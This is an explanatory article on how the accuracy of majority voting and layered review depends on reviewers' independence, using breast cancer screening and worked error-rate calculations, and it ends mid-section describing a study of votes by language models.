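# Majority voting and layered review: how the accuracy of combined human judgments depends on reviewer independence

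## What are majority voting and layered review, and what does it mean for reviewers to be independent?

Majority voting and layered review are two ways of using several people to catch mistakes that one person would let through. Breast cancer screening uses elements of both. A trained reader searches a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer. In England, the screening programme's guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (updated March 2024), requires a second reading. The two readers may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers. Each votes either to send the woman back to routine screening or to recall her for further tests. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023).

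The mammogram is a *case*, one item that somebody has to judge and that has a correct answer. Here the woman either has cancer or does not, whatever the readers think. A drug dose or a document can also be a case.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is passing a case that contains an error or a disease, as when a woman with cancer is given the all-clear. A *false alarm* is flagging a case that is sound, as when a healthy woman has to go through more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious days.

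A single accuracy figure combines misses and false alarms, which makes it badly misleading in screening. Breast screening in England found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high*, 2026). Suppose for simplicity that these were all the cancers present, although screening does miss some. A reader who passed every mammogram without looking at it would miss every cancer but still be right about 991 women in every 1,000, an accuracy of 99.1%. A reader who found 8 of the 9 cancers and raised 40 false alarms would make 41 mistakes per 1,000 women, and so would have a lower accuracy, 95.9%, despite finding most of the cancers.

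The figure counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as one mistake each, and sound mammograms outnumber cancers by about 110 to 1, so it mostly measures how a reader judges healthy women. It also depends on the mix of cases. The reader who never looks would score 50% instead of 99.1% on a test set in which half the women have cancer. A useful description of a reviewer therefore needs two numbers, one for each kind of mistake. Medical papers usually report the corresponding rates of correct judgments, which are *sensitivity* (the share of diseased cases that the reviewer catches) and *specificity* (the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes).

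Careful readers can still produce many false alarms. In 2023-24 the English breast screening programme referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677 of them, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025), so about three in four recalls were false alarms. Because so few of the women screened have cancer, a small error rate among the healthy women is enough to produce that proportion.

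### Votes, layers and arbitration

In a *majority vote*, several reviewers judge the same case, and the answer given by more than half of them becomes the decision. If three radiologists read a mammogram and two flag it, the woman is called back for further tests. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) describes this as a common way to turn individual opinions into a group decision. Its mathematical theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785.

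*Layered review* is a series of checks of the same work, any one of which can stop it. A hospital might have a pharmacist check a doctor's prescription and a nurse check it again before giving the drug, and either can withhold the dose. In a vote, all the reviewers judge every case, whereas in layered review, a later checker sees only the work that the earlier ones let through.

The same three reviewers will produce different mistakes under the two arrangements. A majority vote misses a cancer when at least two of them miss it, while a layered review misses it only when all three do. But a single reviewer can cause a false alarm in a layered review, whereas a majority vote requires two. Layered review therefore produces fewer misses and more false alarms, which may be a good trade when an error could mean a lethal drug dose, and a poor one when stopping work does more harm than missing an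 error.

Two readers of a mammogram could be an example of either majority voting or layered review, depending on what the programme does when they disagree. If it recalls every woman whom at least one reader flags, the readers work as two layers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) note that this rule necessarily lowers specificity. Programmes usually address this by having the two readers discuss the case until they agree, or by *arbitration*, in which a further reviewer decides when the earlier reviewers disagree. English services use either a third reader or a small panel for arbitration.

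Arbitration by a single third reader is close to a majority vote of three, because a third vote can change the result only when the first two readers disagree, and that is when the arbitrator decides. The two methods are equivalent only if the arbitrator would have reached the same opinion without knowing the other two, which is a strong assumption. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues describe, for example, the arbitrator looks at the earlier readers' assessments together with the mammogram.

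The guidance in *Breast screening* states that arbitration can raise specificity but not sensitivity. If both readers miss a cancer, they don't disagree, so the case normally never reaches the arbitrator. A mistake that two or more reviewers make on the same case is a *shared error*, and a process triggered by disagreement cannot detect one. The guidance allows services to send cases that both readers flagged to arbitration, where a shared false alarm may be corrected. Doing the same for cases that both readers passed would mean a third reading of nearly every mammogram in the country.

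### Two meanings of "independent"

The benefit of a second reader therefore depends on how often both readers get the same cases wrong. People usually express this by saying that the readers should be independent, but "independent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Independence can be procedural, meaning that the readers work separately. A strict form of this is *blind review*, in which a reviewer does not know what earlier reviewers concluded. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe a blind option in English screening. When a reader selects it, the computer system hides the first reader's opinion and shows only the word "Entered". The option is not compulsory, and a second reader could still find the first opinion in the paper notes, although busy readers would rarely have time. In the Scottish service, the second reader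 starts out blind but may choose to look up the first reader's opinion and identity. Ordinary usage is looser. Cooper and colleagues write that two expert readers assessed the mammograms in their English data "independently", although the second reader was blind for only about a third of the women.

The other meaning is statistical, and it is the one that matters for how well a vote or a chain of checks works. Reviewers are *independent* in this sense if, once you know the correct answer, learning that one of them erred doesn't change the probability that another did.

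The words "given the correct answer" are needed because competent reviewers tend to agree even when neither has influenced the other and neither is biased. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates this with a court. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, it is more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so more likely that a second competent juror thinks so too. Their opinions are correlated because both are responding to the facts. To find out whether their *mistakes* are correlated, one has to hold the facts fixed. For mammograms, that means checking whether one reader's misses predict the other's among women who have cancer, and separately whether one reader's false alarms predict the other's among healthy women.

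### The two-by-two table of errors

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 women all have cancer, and two readers, A and B, each miss 200 of them. Each table cell gives two counts, one for when the readers' errors are independent and one for when they partly coincide.

| | Reader B catches the cancer | Reader B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A catches the cancer** | independent: 640; coinciding: 680 | independent: 160; coinciding: 120 | 800 |
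| **Reader A misses it** | independent: 160; coinciding: 120 | independent: 40; coinciding: 80 | 200 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With independent errors, B misses 20% of the cancers that A missed (40 of 200) and 20% of those that A caught (160 of 800), so knowing whether A missed a cancer doesn't help predict whether B did. With coinciding errors, B misses 40% of the cancers that A missed and only 15% of those that A caught.

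The *error correlation* is the correlation between two reviewers' right-or-wrong records across cases. For reviewers who tend to err together, it ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When both reviewers have the same error rate, as here, it equals the difference between the two percentages just given, which is 0 for the independent pair and 0.25 (40% minus 15%) for the other pair.

The totals at the edges of the table are the same for both pairs, so a hospital cannot tell from each reader's individual record whether the two readers' errors coincide. But if the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, the independent pair misses 40 cancers and the other pair misses 80.

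Agreement is also a poor guide to independence. The independent readers agree on 68% of these women because both are usually right and occasionally both are wrong. On healthy women, two independent readers who each raise false alarms on 5% of mammograms will agree on 90.5% of them. Agreement on nine mammograms in ten therefore gives no reason to suspect that one reader is copying the other.

Researchers often correct for part of this. De Vries and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance if each reader flagged cases at random at their actual rate. Kappa does not subtract the agreement that comes from both readers being right, so two readers who made no errors would have a kappa of 1 even though they had no errors in common. High agreement shows that the second reader seldom changes the outcome, but not whether this is because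 both readers are good or because both make the same errors.

The bottom right-hand count, the cancers that both readers missed, is the one we most need and the hardest for a screening service to get. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, a template for auditing double reading, concerns cancers that one reader picked up and the other did not, which are the two cells off the diagonal. Screening records show those cancers, but they don't show a cancer that both readers missed until a doctor diagnoses it later, perhaps between two screening rounds, and somebody links the diagnosis to the old mammogram.

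### Why separate rooms are not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), readers who never communicate are not necessarily statistically independent, because two opinions can have a common cause even if neither influences the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. Putting those jurors in separate rooms would not remove the effect of the weather. On a sunny day several may wrongly acquit, so learning that one juror made this error makes it more likely that others did too.

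Differences in how hard the cancers are to see could produce the coinciding errors in the table, even if the readers never communicate. If 200 of the 1,000 cancers are faint and each reader misses 60% of them, and the other 800 are plain and each reader misses 10% of them, then each reader misses 120 faint cancers and 80 plain ones, or 200 in all. If the readers' errors are independent within each group, both readers miss 72 of the faint cancers and 8 of the plain ones, for a total of 80 and an error correlation of 0.25.

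These readers are independent once the difficulty of the case is held fixed along with the answer, but that doesn't help the programme much. On the faint cancers each reader is wrong more often than right, so a majority vote would probably be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension: holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that reviewers are competent on every kind of case that remains.

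### Where shared errors come from

Some cases are hard for everyone, like the faint cancers above, and even reviewers who have never met will fail on them together. A reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may adopt it along with any mistake in it. Smith called this "alliterative error" in a monograph on radiology cited by Cooper and colleagues. People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, so each reviewer relies on the others to be careful when none of them is. Reviewers who depend on the same tool or source can all inherit its faults, particularly if they follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The European Commission now suggests using artificial intelligence to support double reading of mammograms, based on evidence it rates as very low-certainty. This could mean that both readers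 see the same software's opinion.

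## How much would fully independent reviewers improve accuracy?

A group's *independence benchmark* is the accuracy it would reach if each member were exactly as accurate as now but their errors were independent, so that knowing one reviewer was wrong would not help you predict whether another was. Real groups usually fall short of this benchmark, but it is easy to calculate, and you need it to measure how much accuracy a group loses through shared errors.

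### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 assumes that a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote, and that each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the group's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, accuracy falls towards zero, and if *p* is exactly one half, extra voters make no difference. Scholars forgot the theorem for more than a century until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) recount in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

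The probability that the majority is right comes from the binomial formula. For an odd number of voters *n*, let *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 be the smallest majority. Then

P = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = m to h = n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* people out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *h* voters are right. With three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The sum is 0.896, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time.

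| Number of reviewers | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 77.1% | 22.9% |

In the first column, going from one reviewer to three adds 9.6 percentage points, the next two reviewers add 4.6, and the two after that add 2.5. A short proof by Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains both this diminishing return and the reversal in the last column. Two extra votes can change the result only if the original vote was as close as possible. Three reviewers who are right 80% of the time produce a wrong majority by a single vote in 9.6% of cases, and two newcomers are both right 64% of the time, so they rescue about 6.1% of all cases. The original three produce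 a right majority by a single vote in 38.4% of cases, and the newcomers are both wrong 4% of the time, so they spoil about 1.5%. The difference is the gain of 4.6 points. In general, the gain from adding two reviewers to *n* is

C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1).

The last factor is negative when *p* is below one half, so adding reviewers then lowers accuracy. The rest of the expression shrinks as the group grows, because very close votes become rarer.

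Adding reviewers is a weak substitute for using more accurate ones. It takes 15 reviewers who are right 70% of the time to beat five who are right 80% of the time. When each reviewer is right only slightly more than half the time, accuracy improves even more slowly as the group grows. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) gives an approximation in which the group's advantage over a coin toss grows only with the square root of its size, so quadrupling the group doubles the advantage. By that approximation, 101 reviewers who are each right 51% of the time would reach about 58%.

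Calculating misses and false alarms requires applying the formula twice, first with *p* as the reviewers' sensitivity and then with *p* as their specificity, because a reviewer can be above one half on one kind of case and below it on the other. For example, suppose three readers of mammograms each catch 40% of cancers and correctly pass 95% of healthy women. With 9 cancers per 1,000 women, each reader classifies 94.5% of women correctly. A majority vote would raise that figure to 98.7%, but it would find only 35.2% of the cancers, fewer than each reader would find alone.

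### Reviewers of unequal ability

Condorcet assumed that all the voters were equally good. But if one reviewer is right 80% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 74.4% of the time, so the organisation would do better to rely on the best reviewer alone. If the colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 82.6% of the time, so consulting them improves accuracy even though both are weaker than the best reviewer.

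The vote differs from the best reviewer's answer only when the two colleagues agree on a different answer. The simplest way to work out who is more likely to be right in that case is to compare odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25, so the best reviewer is more likely to be right. At 70%, their odds multiply to about 5.4, and the group should follow them. The break-even point is two thirds, where each colleague has odds of 2 and their combined odds equal the best reviewer's 4.

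The same comparison works for any group of independent reviewers. According to Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, the best decision rule multiplies the odds of everyone on each side and adopts the answer of the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each reviewer's weight is

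w = log [p / (1 − p)].

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman give an example with five people in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time.

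The natural-log weights in this example are about 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one. The three weak members together weigh about 1.22, less than a single strong member, so the two strong members decide the outcome whenever they agree. When the strong members disagree, the majority of the weak members decides. Shapley and Grofman point out that many other sets of weights give the same decisions, including 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one. An organisation therefore doesn't need to know its reviewers' accuracy very precisely to benefit from weighting their votes.

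The group does need to know something about each reviewer's accuracy, though. A reviewer who is right half the time should get no weight, and one who is right less often should get a negative weight, so that their vote counts toward the opposite answer. Setting these weights requires a record of cases whose correct answers later became known. Without one, Grofman and colleagues suggest estimating a reviewer's weight from how far their rate of agreement with the majority exceeds one half. This method depends heavily on independence, because if most of the group makes the same mistake, it will give more weight to the reviewers who make it too. Grofman and colleagues also thought, based on work then unpublished, that in large groups the best weights do not improve much on a simple majority.

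Three reviewers of uneven accuracy do at least as well as three equally accurate ones with the same average, provided that average is at least two thirds. Arrhenius and Markström state that uneven groups do at least as well whenever the average is above one half, but one of Grofman and colleagues' examples shows that this can fail in small groups. A group with one perfect member and two who are right 28% of the time averages 52%, but its majority is right only 48.2% of the time. Three members who were each right 52% of the time would reach 53.0%. When an uneven group does have an advantage, it comes from having some very accurate members, not from variety itself.

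### Misses and false alarms across layers

An error gets through a layered review only if every layer misses it, so the miss rates multiply. If each layer misses 20% of the errors that reach it, two layers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and three miss 0.8%. Three such reviewers voting by majority would miss 10.4%. The figures for layers assume that later reviewers are as likely to catch errors their colleagues missed as any other errors. In the earlier example, the two readers' errors partly coincided, so two layers missed 8% of cancers instead of 4%.

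False alarms also accumulate across layers. If each layer wrongly stops 10% of the sound work that reaches it, 90% gets past the first layer, 81% past the second and 72.9% past the third, so three layers stop 27.1% of sound work. Adding the third layer reduces the miss rate by 3.2 percentage points and stops another 8.1% of all sound work. A fourth would reduce the miss rate by only 0.64 points, because so few errors remain, and would stop another 7.3% of all sound work.

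### How many approvals to require

Majority voting and layered review are both special cases of a rule that passes a case if at least *k* of *n* reviewers approve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse this rule for a firm that has to accept good projects and reject bad ones. The binomial formula above gives the chance that a case passes, with *k* in place of *m* and the probability that one reviewer approves in place of *p*. The reviewers just described each approve a sound case with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.2.

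Setting *k* = *n* requires every reviewer to approve a case, as in layered review, while *k* = 1 lets a case through on a single approval. The table shows how three of these reviewers would handle 1,000 documents, 100 of which contain an error.

| Approvals required | Share of flawed documents passed | Share of sound documents stopped | Misses among 1,000 documents | False alarms among 1,000 documents |
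|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% | 48.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.8 | 243.9 |

Requiring three approvals instead of two prevents 9.6 misses but causes 218.7 more false alarms, or about 23 for each miss prevented. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems plausible for a lethal dose, particularly if a false alarm just means a phone call to the prescribing doctor, but much less plausible for a typo in an internal memo. Requiring a single approval would be best only if a false alarm were at least 1.6 times as harmful as a miss.

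*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) states the general principle that *k* should be the smallest number of approvals at which, given the votes, passing a case is worth more than stopping it. In this example, the odds that a document is sound are 9 to 1 before anyone reads it. Each approval multiplies those odds by 4.5, because reviewers approve 90% of sound documents and 20% of flawed ones. Each objection divides them by 8, because reviewers object to 80% of flawed documents and 10% of sound ones. With two approvals and one objection, the odds are 9 × 4.5 × 4.5 / 8, or about 23 to 1, the same figure as before. An objection shifts the odds more than an approval because these reviewers seldom object to sound work.

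The stakes and the mix of cases enter the calculation together, as a single ratio:

β = (share of flawed cases × cost of a miss) / (share of sound cases × cost of a false alarm).

Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of approvals to require never falls as β rises. For the three reviewers in the table, requiring one approval is best when β is between about 0.002 and 0.07, two when it is between about 0.07 and 2.5, and three when it is between about 2.5 and 91. Below about 0.002, it is better to pass everything without review, and above about 91, it is better to stop everything. A simple majority is best when β is 1 and the reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of mistake.

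Because β depends on the share of flawed cases, a rule that suits one setting may be a bad one in another, even if mistakes do the same harm in both. When flaws are rarer, requiring unanimity produces more extra false alarms for each miss it prevents. If only 9 cases in 1,000 were flawed, as with cancers in English breast screening, the same three reviewers would raise about 280 extra false alarms per miss prevented.

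The best rule also depends on the size of the group. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on sound and flawed cases alike, so that one approval exactly cancels one objection. Only the margin of approvals over objections then matters. If β is 20, approvals must outnumber objections by at least three, whatever the size of the group. That means three out of three, four out of five, five out of seven, or 52 out of 101. A high-stakes decision may justify unanimity in a group of three, but in a large group the best rule is close to a simple majority.

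Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* describes the best procedure for independent votes as a weighted supermajority rule. Each person's weight reflects how informative their vote is, and the threshold for the weighted total reflects the stakes and the mix of cases.

Changing *k* reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas adding reviewers can reduce both. If an organisation required four approvals out of five instead of three out of three, misses would fall slightly, from 0.8% to 0.7%, and false alarms would fall from 27.1% to 8.1%. Grofman and colleagues report a similar result for juries that decide by majority, finding that twelve competent jurors convict fewer innocent people and acquit fewer guilty ones than six do. With enough independent reviewers, both error rates could approach zero, but eliminating errors entirely would take infinitely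 many reviewers, as Sah notes of the equivalent theorem for unreliable machine components.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of running an organisation, which correspond to the extremes of the *k*-of-*n* rule. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes up from one manager to the next and needs everyone's approval. In a *polyarchy*, any manager can accept a project, and one that is rejected can go to another manager. Academic publishing works partly like a polyarchy, because a paper rejected by one journal can be sent to another. Two journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, now a classic, before one of them published it.

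If the managers make the same mistakes under either arrangement, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The better arrangement then depends on which mistake does more damage, as does the best choice of *k*. Sah's summary is that a second chance is better than a second hurdle when managers approve bad projects less often than they reject good ones.

However, the managers may not make the same mistakes. A manager whose approval is final has reason to be stricter than one whose approval only sends the project to another check. A manager in a polyarchy should also be wary because a colleague has already rejected some of the projects they see. Sah reports that in the particular cases he and Stiglitz analysed with these adjustments, the polyarchy earned more when the managers' information was very unreliable. This result assumes that managers choose their standards in the organisation's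 interest, but real reviewers may respond to the presence of others by voting strategically or taking less care.

The arrangements also need different amounts of work. In Sah and Stiglitz's committee, every member reads every case, so three members would need 3,000 readings for the 1,000 documents in the table. A three-layer hierarchy would need about 2,560, because later reviewers don't read what earlier ones stopped, and a polyarchy about 1,240, because most documents are sound and pass at the first reading. A majority vote would need about 2,190 if the third reviewer read only the documents on which the first two disagreed, as in arbitration.

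A structure that needs fewer readings can still take longer to decide, because committee members can read at the same time while each layer of a hierarchy has to wait for the one before it. In Sah and Stiglitz's account of delay, the committee is therefore the fastest to approve a case, followed by the polyarchy and then the hierarchy.

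## How much accuracy is lost when reviewers' errors are correlated?

The *dependence penalty* is the independence benchmark minus the accuracy a group actually reaches. It is easiest to calculate for two checks in a row, because it then depends only on how often each reviewer misses an error and on the correlation between their errors. With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the penalty, so any estimate needs further assumptions.

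### Two layers

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share *q* of all errors and that their error correlation is *r*. The share that both of them miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q).

If two reviewers each miss a fraction *q* of errors, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss a fraction *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*) of errors. Independent reviewers would both miss *q*², so the second term is the accuracy lost to correlation. If *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3, both reviewers miss 8.8% of errors instead of 4%. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, gives the equivalent formula for the chance that two votes are both correct.

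In this example, the second reviewer misses 20% of all errors but 44% of those the first reviewer missed, which are the only ones that matter in a layered review. A hospital that tested its second checker on a random sample of prescription errors would find that the checker catches 80% of them, but the checker would catch only 56% of the errors that get past the first checker.

Correlated errors increase the joint miss rate proportionally more when reviewers are careful. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, independence would imply that both miss 0.25%, but with an error correlation of 0.3 both miss about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. If each misses only 1%, the same correlation makes the joint miss rate about 31 times what independence would imply. Multiplying individual miss rates to argue that a process with several checks is almost perfectly safe is therefore most misleading when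 those rates are low.

If the reviewers have different miss rates, q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes

q₁q₂ + r × √[q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)].

When two reviewers have different miss rates, the correlation between their errors can't reach 1. With miss rates of 20% and 5%, it can't exceed about 0.46, because they can both miss at most the 5% that the better one misses. A correlation of 0.46 may look moderate, but at that level the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses, and so adds nothing as a second layer.

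Correlation also makes false alarms overlap, which is a small compensating benefit. Two layers that each stop 10% of sound work would together stop 19% if they were independent, but 16.3% if their errors on sound cases had a correlation of 0.3. The correlation on sound cases may differ from the one on flawed cases, so an organisation has to measure both. As the correlation rises, two equally good layers behave more like a single reviewer, with more misses and fewer false alarms than independent layers would have.

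The error correlation can also be negative, meaning each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. At −0.1, two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 2.4%, fewer than if they were independent. At −0.25, they would miss none. This could happen if one was strong on doses and weak on allergies, and the other the reverse. Negative correlation can also help a vote. If three reviewers are each wrong on a different fifth of the cases, the majority is always right because no two are ever wrong together.

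Strong negative correlation is harder to get in larger groups, though. As Kaniovski points out, if one person is right exactly when another is wrong, a third person must agree with one of them on every case, so three people can't all consistently disagree with one another. The average error correlation among *n* equally accurate reviewers can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three people and −0.1 for eleven.

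### Why pairwise correlations don't settle a majority vote

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.3, both reviewers in any given pair are wrong on 8.8% of cases. How often the majority is wrong also depends on how often all three are wrong together, which these figures don't determine.

Suppose any two of the three reviewers are both wrong on 8.8% of cases. If the third is always wrong on those cases too, the majority is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for independent reviewers. If the third is always right on them, each pair fails on a different 8.8% of cases, so the majority is wrong on 26.4% and right on only 73.6%, less often than a single reviewer.

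The ranking is reversed for layered review. Three layers would miss 8.8% of errors in the arrangement that is best for a majority vote, and none in the arrangement that is worst for it. So even when every reviewer's accuracy and every pairwise correlation are known, the third layer could catch all of the errors that reach it or none of them.

Kaniovski uses linear programming to calculate the range of accuracy a majority could have, given each juror's accuracy and the correlation between jurors. In his example, three jurors are each right 75% of the time and the correlation is 0.2. Their majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 84.4% if they were independent.

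Getting a single answer requires an assumption about how all three votes fit together. If there is no dependence beyond what the pairwise correlations capture, Kaniovski proves that positive correlation always lowers the accuracy of a majority of equally competent jurors, and that negative correlation raises it. A majority of his three jurors would then be right 78.8% of the time. Another option is to choose the pattern of votes closest to independence, in the least-squares sense, that has the required correlation. The majority is then right 84.4% of the time, exactly as if the jurors were independent, and he proves that accuracy matches the independent case for any correlation for which the solution is valid. I think a penalty calculated from pairwise correlations alone is therefore partly an artefact of the assumption.

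Under the pairwise-only assumption, adding reviewers can also make a group less accurate. Suppose each reviewer is right 60% of the time and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.2. A majority vote would be right 61.9% of the time with three reviewers, 61.3% with five, 59.4% with seven and 53.3% with eleven, so a vote among eleven would be less accurate than a single reviewer. Eleven independent reviewers would be right 75.3% of the time.

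Adding two reviewers can still change the majority decision only when the vote is close. If the reviewers are interchangeable, adding two improves accuracy only if the enlarged group is right by one vote more often than it is wrong by one vote. Independent reviewers who are right more than half the time always meet this condition. The five correlated reviewers don't, because they are right by one vote in 17.3% of cases and wrong by one vote in 19.2%.

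Kaniovski proves that under this assumption, adding people eventually increases accuracy. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.28, accuracy dips from 81.5% with three reviewers to 81.3% with five, then rises to 82.2% with seven. However, large groups can satisfy the assumption only if the correlation is weak. If reviewers are right 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, the assumption can't hold for groups larger than eleven, which is too few for accuracy to recover.

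### The one-factor model

A more common approach is to assume that a single shared influence makes reviewers err together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a model of this kind. Such models are also standard in credit risk, where many borrowers may default together.

Every case has a shared score *W*, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It stands for whatever pushes all the reviewers in the same direction on that case, such as its difficulty. Each reviewer also has a private score *ε* for the case, drawn independently from the same distribution. The two combine into a total score

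Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

The square roots keep the variance of *Z* at 1. The reviewer is right if *Z* falls below a cutoff, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *p* is the reviewer's accuracy. For an accuracy of 80%, the cutoff is about 0.84, because 80% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. The *latent correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two reviewers' total scores, which nobody observes directly.

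With a latent correlation of 0.25, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall is right on about 83% of cases where *W* is 0, 65% where it is 1 and 43% where it is 2. Reviewers are independent once *W* is fixed, so in an infinitely large committee the share of members who are right on a case equals the probability for that value of *W*. The majority is right where *W* is 0 or 1 and wrong where it is 2, and adding more members can't change that.

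The turning point, where exactly half the members are right, is at W = Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The chance that a case lies beyond it is the error rate of an endless committee:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, this floor is about 4.6% at a latent correlation of 0.25 and 11.7% at 0.5. Li and Hai also prove that if the latent correlation is positive on both sound and flawed cases, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate all error.

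The latent correlation is usually much larger than the error correlation. A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29 for reviewers who are right 80% of the time, and only about 0.20 for reviewers who are right 95% of the time. Someone who measured an error correlation of 0.3 among the 80% reviewers and used it as the latent correlation in the formula for the floor would get 6.2%, about half the correct figure of 11.9%.

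The table gives the model's results for reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time.

| | Independent | Latent correlation 0.25 | Latent correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Errors missed by two layers | 4.0% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Errors missed by three layers | 0.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Majority of three wrong | 10.4% | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| Majority of five wrong | 5.8% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
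| Endless majority wrong | 0% | 4.6% | 11.7% |

At a latent correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large committee is less accurate than three independent reviewers. The accuracy lost to correlation also grows with group size, from 5.7 percentage points for a majority vote of three to 8.9 points for a majority vote of five, because larger groups have more to gain from independence. The loss is proportionally greater in layered review, where three correlated layers miss about six times as many errors as three independent layers would.

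### How correlation changes the number of approvals to require

Correlation affects which voting rule is best, as well as how accurate each rule is. For the three independent document reviewers described earlier, requiring three approvals instead of two causes about 23 extra false alarms for each miss it prevents. With a latent correlation of 0.5 on both sound and flawed documents, it causes only about 12, so unanimity is worthwhile even when a miss is much less harmful relative to a false alarm.

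When reviewers' errors are correlated, two approvals are weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were independent, so a lone objection deserves more weight. The best rule depends on β, the ratio from the previous section that combines the stakes with the mix of cases. Requiring two approvals out of three is best when β is between about 0.22 and 1.4, compared with 0.07 to 2.5 for independent errors. Ignoring the reviewers and stopping everything is better when β is above about 16, compared with 91 for independent errors.

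If the correlation is stronger on flawed cases than on sound ones, unanimous approval can even be evidence that a case is flawed. Suppose, as an extreme example, that nine reviewers each approve 75% of sound cases independently, but always vote the same way on flawed cases and approve 25% of them. All nine approve only 7.5% of sound cases, since somebody usually objects, but they approve 25% of flawed ones. Eight approvals and one objection would prove that a case is sound, because the reviewers never disagree on a flawed one. Li and Hai show a milder version with nine voters, in which unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals out of nine. No rule of the form "pass if at least *k* approve" can use this difference, because any such rule that passes a case with eight approvals also passes one with nine.

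### A test on votes by language models

Li and Hai tested these ideas on 174,384 votes cast by 28 language models. The correlations they measured are therefore not estimates for human reviewers, but the study is a useful check on whether measured correlations can predict how a group will perform.

The models approved or rejected items with known answers in four tasks. They judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer to a question was true or a popular misconception. Each model voted four times on every item. Li and Hai estimated error rates and latent correlations from the odd-numbered items, then predicted how committees of three to nine voters would do on the even-numbered items under every possible approval threshold.

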